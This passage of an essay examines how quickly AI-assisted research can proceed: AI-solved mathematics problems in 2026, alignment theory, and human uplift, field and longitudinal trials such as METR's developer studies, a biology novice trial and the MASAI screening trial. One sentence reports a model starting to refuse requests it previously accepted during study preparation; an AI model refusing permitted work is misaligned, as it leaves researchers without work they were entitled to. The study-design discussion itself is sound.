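Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) are more confident of an acceleration in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth*. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to runaway growth within six years, and bottlenecks do not prevent it if automation spreads fast enough. But those bottlenecks come from tasks that AI has yet to take over, not from the difficulty of dividing up the tasks it already does, so the result leaves Trammell's question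 open.

### AI mathematics in 2026

Pure mathematics and theoretical computer science require very little besides thought, so they are a good place to look for problems that only decades of consecutive work can solve. Several problems that seemed to be of this kind were solved quickly in 2026.

One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula of a certain form. The hypothesis was that for some constant c above zero, every method of solving 3-SAT with n variables needs time of at least 2^(cn). As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, OpenAI's system found a method whose running time is, apart from a minor factor, 2 to the power of

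O(n × log log n / √(log n))

The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the method eventually beats 2^(cn) for any fixed c, and the hypothesis is false.

The model found its argument on 16 October, and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, followed a day later, according to a Chinese news report by 张 (2026), *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*. Anthropic published a refutation of its own. Within days of the announcement, two computer scientists, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, had posted simpler proofs, and by late November an elementary one had appeared, according to Cook (2026), *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

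The question had been open for 27 years, but answering it clearly did not take 27 years of consecutive thought. The same is true of the cycle double cover conjecture, a statement about tracing loops through networks. Mathematicians had failed to prove it for half a century when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so, as Scientific American reported. According to Spencer's *AI solves 50 year old maths problem in one hour*, the proof took about an hour, fills two pages and uses nothing newer than the 1980s. Someone could have found it forty years ago. The years a problem has stood open are a poor measure of its serial depth, since they include the time when people were trying something else or had given up.

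Soares could reply that these were the easy problems. Willison (2026) made a similar point in August, when OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade, each for under $2,000. Willison noted that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The much larger release of 6 October, which contained 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, did come with a success rate. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, thought that the release might be more progress in theoretical computer science than the previous three decades had brought. He added that the AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it tried.

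Some of the other 90% may need a long chain of new concepts, but they may also have gone unsolved for more ordinary reasons, such as too little computing. The most famous of them is P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Fortnow (2026) says in *Another Step Towards Optiland* that it will take new techniques that AI won't invent on its own. He also admits that in 2022 he did not imagine AI finding proofs itself within five years, which is a reason to treat his view as tentative.

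It is hard to say how new the AI's ideas have been. For a well-known problem about distances between points in the plane, an OpenAI model used fairly advanced number theory in a way that the mathematician Noga Alon called elegant and clever. Its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow took a weekend and used a method similar to that of two human mathematicians, though OpenAI told Scientific American that their work had not influenced the proof. Both results look more like new uses of existing tools than like Grothendieck's rebuilding of a field. But the proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how waves focus, rests on a new auxiliary equation and also settles two other famous conjectures.

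OpenAI's work on physics comes closest to a test of sequential thought. According to 张, a model proved on 9 September that a simplified theory of particle forces exists mathematically, and on 18 September it proved the same for quantum chromodynamics, the full theory of the strong nuclear force. The simplified theory is a sub-problem of the full one. If the later proof built on the earlier one, the model went from one major result to the next in nine days. Checking by computer took longer than that, finishing on 16 October.

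None of this evidence distinguishes faster thinking from more thinking in parallel. A model that solves a problem over a weekend may have followed one long line of thought very quickly or thousands of short ones at once. The difference hardly matters for mathematics, but only speed would help with a problem that needs one long line of thought.

### From mathematics to alignment theory

All these problems came with an exact statement. Impagliazzo and Paturi had already turned a vague sense that 3-SAT is hard into a hypothesis that somebody could refute. Much of alignment theory still needs that conceptual work. Researchers want to know when an AI system will keep accepting correction as it becomes more capable, but they first have to agree on what counts as accepting correction. Lean can check that a theorem follows from a definition, but not that the definition describes the system a company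 is about to release.

An AI that solves one problem in ten is therefore extremely useful if a computer can identify the correct solutions. But if it proposes ten plausible theories of alignment and nine are wrong, people may be no better off than before, and running it 50 times faster would give them 500 theories to choose from in the same time.

*Can we safely automate alignment research* divides the field along these lines. It presents work that researchers can judge by experiment or formal proof as the most promising, and proposes doing a great deal of that first to help people automate the conceptual research safely. The plan sounds reasonable and resembles the gradual craft that one of Soares's critics had in mind, but it relies on the unproven assumption that the checkable work will make the conceptual research easier to judge.

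Soares expected only a handful of years between early AGI and the point where alignment has to work. In five years, AI theorists who think 50 times as fast as people could do 250 years of consecutive thinking, ten times what his longest pieces of research need. His problem would then disappear, provided that the AI can do conceptual work and people can tell when it has succeeded.

The tests would still take time, as Amodei's rounds of animal experiments do. A theory that needed ten revisions, each waiting on a three-month training run, would take two and a half years however fast the theorists thought. People would also have to understand the result. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes even OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts as raw research data, and the company has asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

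The mathematical results are a reason to leave well-posed theoretical questions to later AI and to use limited human research time now to formulate such questions. Fast AI theorists could do for alignment what they did for 3-SAT if they had a precise definition of accepting correction and an agreed way to test whether it fits a real system, but their extra speed is of little use without these.

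## Running studies with human participants while models change

AIs working on theory might do decades of thinking in a few years, but an uplift study, which compares people with and without AI, still runs at the pace of its participants. Meanwhile, AI companies keep releasing new models.

A 2025 biology trial shows which parts of a human study take time. Active Site, a nonprofit that tests how useful AI is in biology, wanted to know whether AI models help beginners with the kinds of laboratory work used to produce a virus. It recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

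### From the question to the published paper

The team first had to decide what to measure. AI can help a lot at this stage by searching earlier studies, drafting the plan and calculating how many people the trial needs. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had experience running uplift studies, and one suggested using AI agents as pilot participants to expose badly designed tasks. But an AI agent cannot show how often beginners will make physical mistakes. Active Site had assumed that 18.8% of the people without AI would complete the core tasks, and only about a third as many did. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots next time, which would require more volunteers and laboratory time before the main trial.

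An ethics committee then had to approve the plan and every later change to it. AI can write the application, but researchers still have to wait for the committee. On the trial's second day, so few participants had passed the opening exercise that the team relaxed the rule for moving on. If approval for that change had taken a month, the trial would have lost half its laboratory time.

Recruitment depends on how many suitable people live nearby and are free. Active Site needed participants for four hours a day, five days a week, all summer, and most of its recruits were undergraduates from around Boston. AI can write the advertisements, screen the replies and arrange the timetable, but a team that relies on students and misses one summer may still have to wait for the next. Other groups are harder to recruit. No study can enrol actual bioterrorists, and one researcher interviewed by Paskov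 and colleagues had studied law students because practising lawyers cost too much.

Randomization (deciding by chance who gets the AI) takes a computer seconds, but Active Site assigned all 153 people in one batch, so the first to sign up had to wait for the last.

The exposure then took place over 39 sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. AI could not have shortened this step, and researchers could have done so only by asking a smaller question.

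The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Instruments did most of the measuring, and AI could speed up the rest of the work, especially reading records. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wondered in a post for METR how anyone could go through hundreds of pages of conversations to find where a model had given bad advice. AI labour is well suited to that task, provided that people check a sample of its judgements.

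The team wrote its analysis code before learning who was in which group, so getting the main result took little more than running it. The paper still took 180 days to appear after the last session, about three times as long as the laboratory phase. Some of that time probably needed people, since an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts had to judge whether publication was safe. But AI could have saved more time here than at any point since recruitment. If everything after the last session had been instant, the results would have come out in late August 2025.

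### What the beginners achieved

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The ratio between the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting a beginner's chance of success by three quarters, but also with AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

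The trial was too small for such low success rates. Hong and colleagues had planned for AI to raise completion from 18.8% to 40.4%, and about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that. At the rate they saw, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual statistical standard, a trial needs about 320 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for new causal claims, which would raise the number to about 540. The trial would therefore have needed four to seven times as many beginners.

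Other measurements give more reason to think that AI helped a little. In a task that involved keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Still, it makes it unlikely that those models had a very large effect on those beginners.

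That surprised most forecasters. Before anyone knew the results, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%, and superforecasters came closest, predicting 8% and 16%.

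The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they saw the trial's results. They expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated with newer models in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those numbers may be too low, since AI scores on written tests have tended to exceed forecasts.

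A faster kind of study produced a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues had beginners solve biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The two studies differ in more than the setting, but a regulator who had seen only the computer study would probably have expected AI to help far more in the laboratory than Active Site found.

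Before Active Site's trial, little laboratory evidence was available to compare with such results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists two earlier laboratory trials, one with eight participants and one with ten.

### Which models the result describes

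Participants in the AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the team added new models as they came out.

| Date | Stage of the trial | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Before 26 June 2025 | Question, ethics approval, recruitment, randomization | OpenAI's o3 outscores 94% of expert virologists on a test in their own specialties |
| 26 June 2025 | First laboratory session | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and other GPT-4 models |
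| 7 August 2025 | 28th of 39 sessions | The team adds GPT-5 |
| 18 August 2025 | 35th session | The team adds Claude Opus 4.1 |
| 22 August 2025 | Last session | No change |
| 18 February 2026 | Publication | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 are already out |

By the time the paper appeared, all three companies had replaced the models that the participants had used for most of the summer. The replacements were soon outdated too. In November 2026, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* used Opus 4.6 as the weaker model in a comparison with Anthropic's Fable 5.

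Adding models during the trial kept the tools closer to what a real beginner could have used that summer, but made it less clear what the trial measured. Participants had GPT-5 for less than a third of the sessions and Opus 4.1 for only the last five. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping the model version fixed, which gives a clearer result, but about a model that may be obsolete sooner. Researchers often can't do this without the developer's help. One interviewee in Paskov and colleagues' study found, while still preparing an experiment, that a model had begun refusing requests it used to accept, and the old version was no longer available.

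An outdated result can still be useful. Righetti argues that the trial gave researchers a first measure of what beginners can do without AI, which experts had disagreed about for years. It also showed that a high score on written tests need not carry over to lab work. He proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quick tests that companies run on every model. Between trials, companies would rely on the quick tests, and would tighten a model's safeguards if the next trial turned out badly. As he points out, this works only for releases that a company can reverse. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the company can't add safeguards to their copies.

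### METR's developer trials

Studies that need no laboratory can move faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, measured how long 16 programmers took to complete 246 real tasks. Each developer listed work they wanted to do on software they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task with equal probability. Every developer worked both with and without AI, so METR did not need two separate groups. The developers worked with AI tools from February to June 2025, and the paper came out in July.

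The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%. Afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%, so their opinions could not replace the measurement. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. By the time the study was published, the beginners in Boston were already using the successors to those models, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. With 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, it should have given a more precise answer. METR (2026) gave these estimates in a February note on changing the design.

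| Trial | Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, but METR's main worry was that some developers and tasks were missing from the data. More developers now declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were holding back some tasks because the coin flip might force them to do those tasks without AI. One compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

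For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. With AI, six of them take nine hours each and the other four take two hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 62, a saving of 38%. If the developer excludes the four tasks that AI speeds up most from the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

METR's data show some sign of this pattern. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% overall but 12% on tasks where the developers had predicted a large gain. However, no reanalysis can include the tasks that developers never submitted.

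METR also found that some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some people away. It concluded that AI was likely speeding developers up by early 2026, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much.

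### Finding people without AI

METR cut the pay and used newer AI at the same time, so nobody can tell how many of the missing developers more money would have brought back. METR thinks shorter, better-paid experiments might help. Active Site kept a group away from AI for a whole summer by lending participants laptops, blocking AI on the devices and the network, and putting the two groups in separate rooms. Only four of the 76 people in the internet group later reported using AI to help with the study, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

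But those people gave up AI for four hours a day, on work they had never done before. An experienced programmer who gives it up for months of ordinary work loses income and falls behind colleagues. The few who would agree are likely those who gain least from AI, so paying them would fill the group without making it representative.

Participants in the control group can also cheat more easily than in a drug trial, where they usually can't get the drug. AI now comes built into search engines and office software, and participants in the same class or workplace pick up ideas from one another even if they follow the rules.

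The participants will have changed as well. If someone has written every report with AI for five years and then works for a week without it, that week is useful evidence of what happens when people lose AI, but it doesn't show how people worked before they had it. For that comparison, researchers need people who have rarely used AI, and they are becoming scarcer every year. More funding later can't replace them, which is the best argument for collecting some human data early, even before anyone knows exactly how to use it.

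METR's newest pilot compares two models, so it doesn't need a group working without AI. Participants had eight hours each to make a program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. People are probably much more willing to accept an older model than none, so researchers may be able to keep using this design. However, it shows only how much better one model is than another. If an earlier trial had found that Opus 4.6 doubled people's speed on the same task, researchers could multiply the two figures and estimate that Fable 5 makes people 3.6 times as fast as they are without AI. Without such a trial, they can't tell how much faster people work with either model than without AI.

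Researchers can also avoid the problem by using existing records. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data on 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They could compare firms that had adopted the tools with firms that had not yet done so, without asking anyone to give the tools up. Coding productivity rose, but not all of the gain reached the firms' output, partly because colleagues had to spend longer reviewing the code. The firms chose when to adopt, so other changes at the same time could distort the comparison. A company could avoid this by releasing a tool to randomly chosen customers first, but the comparison would last only until everyone had the tool.

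Surveys are even cheaper. In METR's May survey of how people use AI (METR, 2026), respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

### Designs that outlast a model

Researchers can supply part of the missing comparison by recording a baseline now. They would give people a fixed set of tasks without AI, keep the instructions, materials and scoring rules, and compare the results with those of later groups who have AI. They would have to pay for the data before anyone knows whether it will be needed. Active Site's internet group already provides one such baseline, but five of its 76 participants succeeded, so the true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 15%. If 12% of a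 later AI group succeeded, AI might have helped them a lot or not at all. Even a large baseline cannot show how the students of 2030 would have done without AI, because their schooling will have been different.

A standing panel of people who have agreed to take part in future studies shortens recruitment, so that a new trial can begin within days of a model's release. The organisers have to pay members to stay and replace those who leave. Ten of METR's original 16 developers took part in its second trial, less than a year after the first. Members also get better at the tasks and at using AI. That is tolerable in trials of experienced programmers, but a trial of beginners, like Active Site's, can't reuse people who have already spent eight weeks in a laboratory, so its panel could only be a waiting list of people who have not started.

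Pre-approved protocols reduce the wait for ethics review. The committee approves a general plan in advance, with rules for changes such as replacing one model with another of the same kind. This work is wasted if the study never runs, and the committee has to anticipate models that don't exist yet. It would reasonably want to review the plan again if a new model could operate laboratory equipment as well as give advice. Researchers would still need a separate promise from the developer to keep the same model version available until the trial ends.

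### RECOVERY and platform trials

A platform trial combines these ideas. It has one protocol and one shared control group, and its organisers add new treatments as they appear and drop each one once they have an answer about it. The best-known example is RECOVERY, a British trial that Peter Horby and Martin Landray led from the University of Oxford to test treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19.

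The trial team had a first draft of the protocol on 10 March 2020, and the first patient joined nine days later. Doctors at more than 170 hospitals enrolled patients, and a computer assigned each one to usual care alone or to usual care plus one of several existing drugs. In early June the team stopped giving new patients hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that had raised great hopes, because it did not reduce deaths. On 8 June it stopped assigning patients to dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, because it had enough patients to tell whether the drug worked.

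The investigators announced the dexamethasone result on 16 June. They later reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that 22.9% of the 2,104 patients on dexamethasone died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of the 4,321 on usual care. Among patients on ventilators, the figures were 29.3% and 41.4%. The National Health Service adopted the drug for patients who needed oxygen or ventilation on the day of the announcement, 98 days after the first draft of the protocol. The trial continued with other treatments.

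RECOVERY did this without today's AI. Its organisers asked doctors to fill in very short forms and took much of the follow-up data from existing health records. Regulators and ethics reviewers considered the trial ahead of others. Patients were already arriving at the hospitals, and death within 28 days is easy to measure and quick to appear. Even so, the trial could not be shorter than the 28 days needed to follow up a patient.

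An AI version would treat each model as a drug. Righetti suggests something close to this, a continuous trial that keeps recruiting participants as companies release new models. Testing four models with 75 people in each group would take 600 participants in four separate trials, but 375 in one platform trial with a shared control group.

The platform is harder to run than RECOVERY for two reasons. First, dexamethasone did not change between March and June, and doctors could keep using it for years after the trial, whereas a result about an AI model may be out of date within months. Second, the control group changes. People recruited in December may have used AI far more than those recruited in June, so the organisers should compare each model only with control participants who joined in the same period. Models that arrive at different times can then share only part of the control group, which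 reduces the saving from sharing it. If the organisers can no longer find people willing to work without AI, they will have to use an old model as the control, which would leave the platform with the same gap as METR's pilot.

It would also need a steady supply of beginners. A laboratory with 160 places, slightly more than the number of participants in Active Site's trial, could start 20 people a week on an eight-week course, or about a thousand a year. If it split them between one model and a control group, enrolling 75 in each would take seven and a half weeks, and the last to join would finish after about 16 weeks. With three models and a control group, the last would finish after 23 weeks. Righetti says that adding a model is straightforward once the participants are there. That is true if everyone may use every model, as in Active Site's trial, but not if the organisers want a separate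 result for each model.

If success stayed as rare as in Active Site's study, even those 75 participants per group would leave the result just as uncertain. A group size of 320 would be enough to detect a doubling in the success rate, but testing one model against a control group would then take 40 weeks. A second laboratory of the same size would cut that to 24 weeks, including eight at the end waiting for the final recruits to finish.

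## Field trials, slow effects and rare failures

Opening a second laboratory shortens a trial that has too few places for its participants. AI companies with millions of users rarely have that problem. They can quickly study rare accidents whose risk stays the same from day to day, because observing many people briefly is then as good as observing a few people for a long time. But however many users they have, they still need two years to study an effect that takes two years to appear.

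### Adding up user-years

Researchers count this kind of observation in user-years. Ten people who use a product for a year provide ten user-years, and so do 120 people who use it for a month.

Suppose a company wants to show that its AI assistant causes a certain kind of serious accident less than once in 10,000 user-years. If the true rate is p per user-year, the probability of seeing no accidents in n user-years is about e^(−pn). The company needs n to be so large that a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring if the rate were as high as p. Solving e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn = 2.996, so

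n ≈ 3/p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company needs 30,000 accident-free user-years. It could get them from 30,000 users in a year or from a million users in 11 days.

This assumes that the company hears about every accident. If it hears about only half of them, it needs 60,000 user-years to support the same claim. If it hears about all of them and one happens during the test, it needs about 47,000.

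*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. About 1.09 people die on US roads for every 100 million miles driven, so a self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that it does better. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its driverless cars now cover more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, 275 million miles takes 16 months.

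Measuring a rate takes far longer than showing that it is below some limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if self-driving cars were exactly as deadly as human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles before anyone could estimate its death rate to within 20%. That would take Waymo 42 years at its current pace. Rates of more common events take less time to measure. Waymo estimates that in 220 million miles of driving, its cars had 47 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, a 94% reduction, which implies about three such crashes instead of about 50.

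These calculations are valid only if the miles are driven in similar conditions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% above the human rate. Another ten million miles in Phoenix would do little to show whether Waymo's cars crash more often than human drivers in Austin.

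Chatbots raise the same difficulty. Observing a million students for 11 days in July reveals little about what happens during exams. The risk can also change suddenly if someone finds a way to misuse the model and posts it online, or if the company replaces the model. The old user-years are then evidence about the new model only to the extent that it behaves like the old one.

### Effects that build up slowly

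If an AI companion eventually caused a serious breakdown in one user in a hundred, but never before eighteen months of use, researchers who watched a million new users for 11 days would collect 30,000 user-years of data and see none of these breakdowns. Watching 300 people for two years would give them only 600 user-years but a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Drug regulators allow for this delay. The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline on long-term medicines, recommends testing a new drug on about 1,500 people in total. It also recommends treating 300 to 600 people for six months and 100 for a full year, because some serious side effects may appear only after six months. If none of the 100 has a serious reaction, the rule of three puts the true one-year rate below 3%. Treating 1,200 people for a month would provide as many patient-years but would not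 reveal side effects that appear only after six months.

Other harms may depend on the total amount of exposure, which researchers can sometimes deliver faster. Someone who talks to a chatbot for four hours a day reaches 120 hours in a month, while someone who talks to it for an hour a day takes four months. But the second person has had three more months to drift away from friends or make new ones. Heavy use may also affect people differently from light use, so the faster trial mainly provides evidence about heavy users.

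A study of how an AI tutor at age six affects reading at age twelve takes six years. Researchers can halve this by following one group from six to nine and another from nine to twelve at the same time, then joining the two records. The method relies on the older group having had much the same early childhood as the younger one. It fails for AI tutoring because most children who are nine in 2026 learned to read without an AI tutor.

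Institutions also need time to adapt. FutureEd describes a randomized trial in which students felt less motivated after their teachers got an AI assistant, and students of weaker teachers scored lower on final exams. Alp Sungu, the lead author, suspects that teachers were relying too heavily on the AI. A school that noticed this might retrain its teachers the following year, or withdraw the assistant. The trial would have to run beyond its first year to show how well either response worked, however many schools took part.

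### The Swedish mammography trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, needed very many participants and a long wait. Sweden regularly invites women for mammograms, and two radiologists normally read each one. In one group of the trial, an AI system gave every mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more.

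| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 12 April 2021 | The first women join |
| 28 July 2022 | Enrolment reaches 80,033, enough for a planned safety analysis |
| 7 December 2022 | Enrolment ends at 105,934 |
| August 2023 | First results on workload and cancers found at screening |
| December 2024 | Two years have passed since the last woman joined |
| March 2025 | Screening results for all the women |
| January 2026 | Results on cancers found between screenings |

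The workload result needed no follow-up because the researchers only had to count readings. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, August 2023) reported 46,345 readings with AI and 83,231 without it, a reduction of 44.3%. Radiologists also found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without it, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052).

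Data from more women strengthened that second result. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported 338 cancers detected in the AI group and 262 in the other. The detection rate was 29% higher in the AI group, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0021).

Neither report could show whether the extra cancers mattered. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the patient, and a screening programme can raise its detection rate by finding more of these. The researchers therefore had to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one, or within two years. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive, and there should be fewer of them if AI helps radiologists find dangerous tumours earlier.

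In January 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The team had decided in advance to accept anything up to 20% higher, so AI passed the test narrowly. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) wrongly presented the 12% reduction as proven.

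Gommers and colleagues also report that screening caught 80.5% of all cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. The difference is statistically significant, but the percentage would have risen even if every extra cancer found with AI had been harmless, because each one counts as caught by screening. Interval cancers are the better test, but by the usual formula, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction in them. That is eleven times as many women as MASAI had, and the trial would still have to follow them for two years.

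MASAI took almost 58 months from the first mammogram to the final paper. Enrolment took 20 months, follow-up of the last woman took 24, and another 14 passed before publication. More screening sites could have shortened enrolment. AI labour might have saved much of the last 14 months, although some of that time may have gone to collecting medical records, since Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that every participant had completed follow-up by December 2025. If enrolment and everything after follow-up had been instant, the trial would still have taken two years.

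Many Swedish regions had already started using AI for screening by the time the final results came out. They knew that it saved work and found additional cancers, and they could go back to two readers if the interval cancer results were bad. It will take longer to learn whether fewer women die. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, also wants to study the same women in later screening rounds.

### Emotional dependence on chatbots

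Trials of how chatbots affect their users' lives have been much shorter than MASAI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports the best-known one, in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Those who used the chatbot most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people.

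But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot. The trial therefore gives better evidence about the differences between voice and text than about whether chatbots make people lonely.

Kirk and colleagues (2025) addressed part of this problem in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* by randomly varying how strongly the AI tried to build a relationship. About 3,500 people took part in their trials, and some used the AI for a month. Participants enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions at first, but less as the weeks went by, while their attachment and their wish for future AI companionship grew. A study lasting one afternoon would have detected only the initial enjoyment.

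A month is too short to show how dependence develops. The attachment might keep growing, or it might fade as the enjoyment did, and someone who relies on a chatbot after a divorce may or may not have returned to friends a year later. To find out, researchers need a longitudinal study, which follows the same people for months or years, including those who stop using the chatbot.

### Loss of skill

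Some of the evidence that people lose skills when they rely on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI system that points out possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after.

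The fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, and it appeared quickly. But the study was observational, and the centres became much busier, performing 795 colonoscopies in the first three months and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Tired or hurried doctors could account for some of the change. Three months is also too short to know whether the decline continued, levelled off or reversed once doctors got used to working both with and without AI.

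The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they already had a skill to lose. Trainees who use AI from their first day may never acquire that skill, and a study of them would have to last as long as their training. It would also need some trainees who learn without AI, and hospitals may become reluctant to train anyone that way, much as METR's programmers became reluctant to give up their AI tools.

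Students show a similar pattern over shorter periods. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) cites an experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse than other students on a later exam without it. A version that guided students without giving answers avoided the harm. Columbia University's *aiX Weekly* (2026) describes two larger studies, one that followed 26,811 students and one of 500,000 grades at Berkeley. Both found a gap between homework and exam scores in courses where AI could do much of the work. The gap may mean that students learned less, but it would also appear if they learned as much as before and handed in better homework. Following the same students into later courses that depend on the material would help distinguish these explanations.

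### AI tutors and the school calendar

Researchers in schools have to fit their trials around terms, holidays and tests. Oreopoulos and Low ran their trial in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, during the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. In some grades, students who were behind in mathematics practised on Khan Academy, a learning website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. In other grades, such students had their usual extra lessons.

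The two school years lasted 21 months, but the schedule guaranteed only 31 weeks of tutoring that counted towards the results. Schools spent several weeks each term deciding which students needed help and several more testing them, and AI labour could not have brought the spring test forward. The researchers had to leave out the first term because the district was changing its test. They also lost two of the original twenty schools, one because it moved students between grades and the other because it was short of staff. A third school took part for a year before dropping out of the comparison.

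Students in the tutoring grades gained about 0.06 standard deviations per school year, roughly what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. They rarely used Khanmigo, the AI tutor. The typical student messaged it on a third of practice days, and in only 17% of sessions where they made a mistake. The gains came mostly in the second year, when students practised more, so a one-year trial would have made the programme look weaker.

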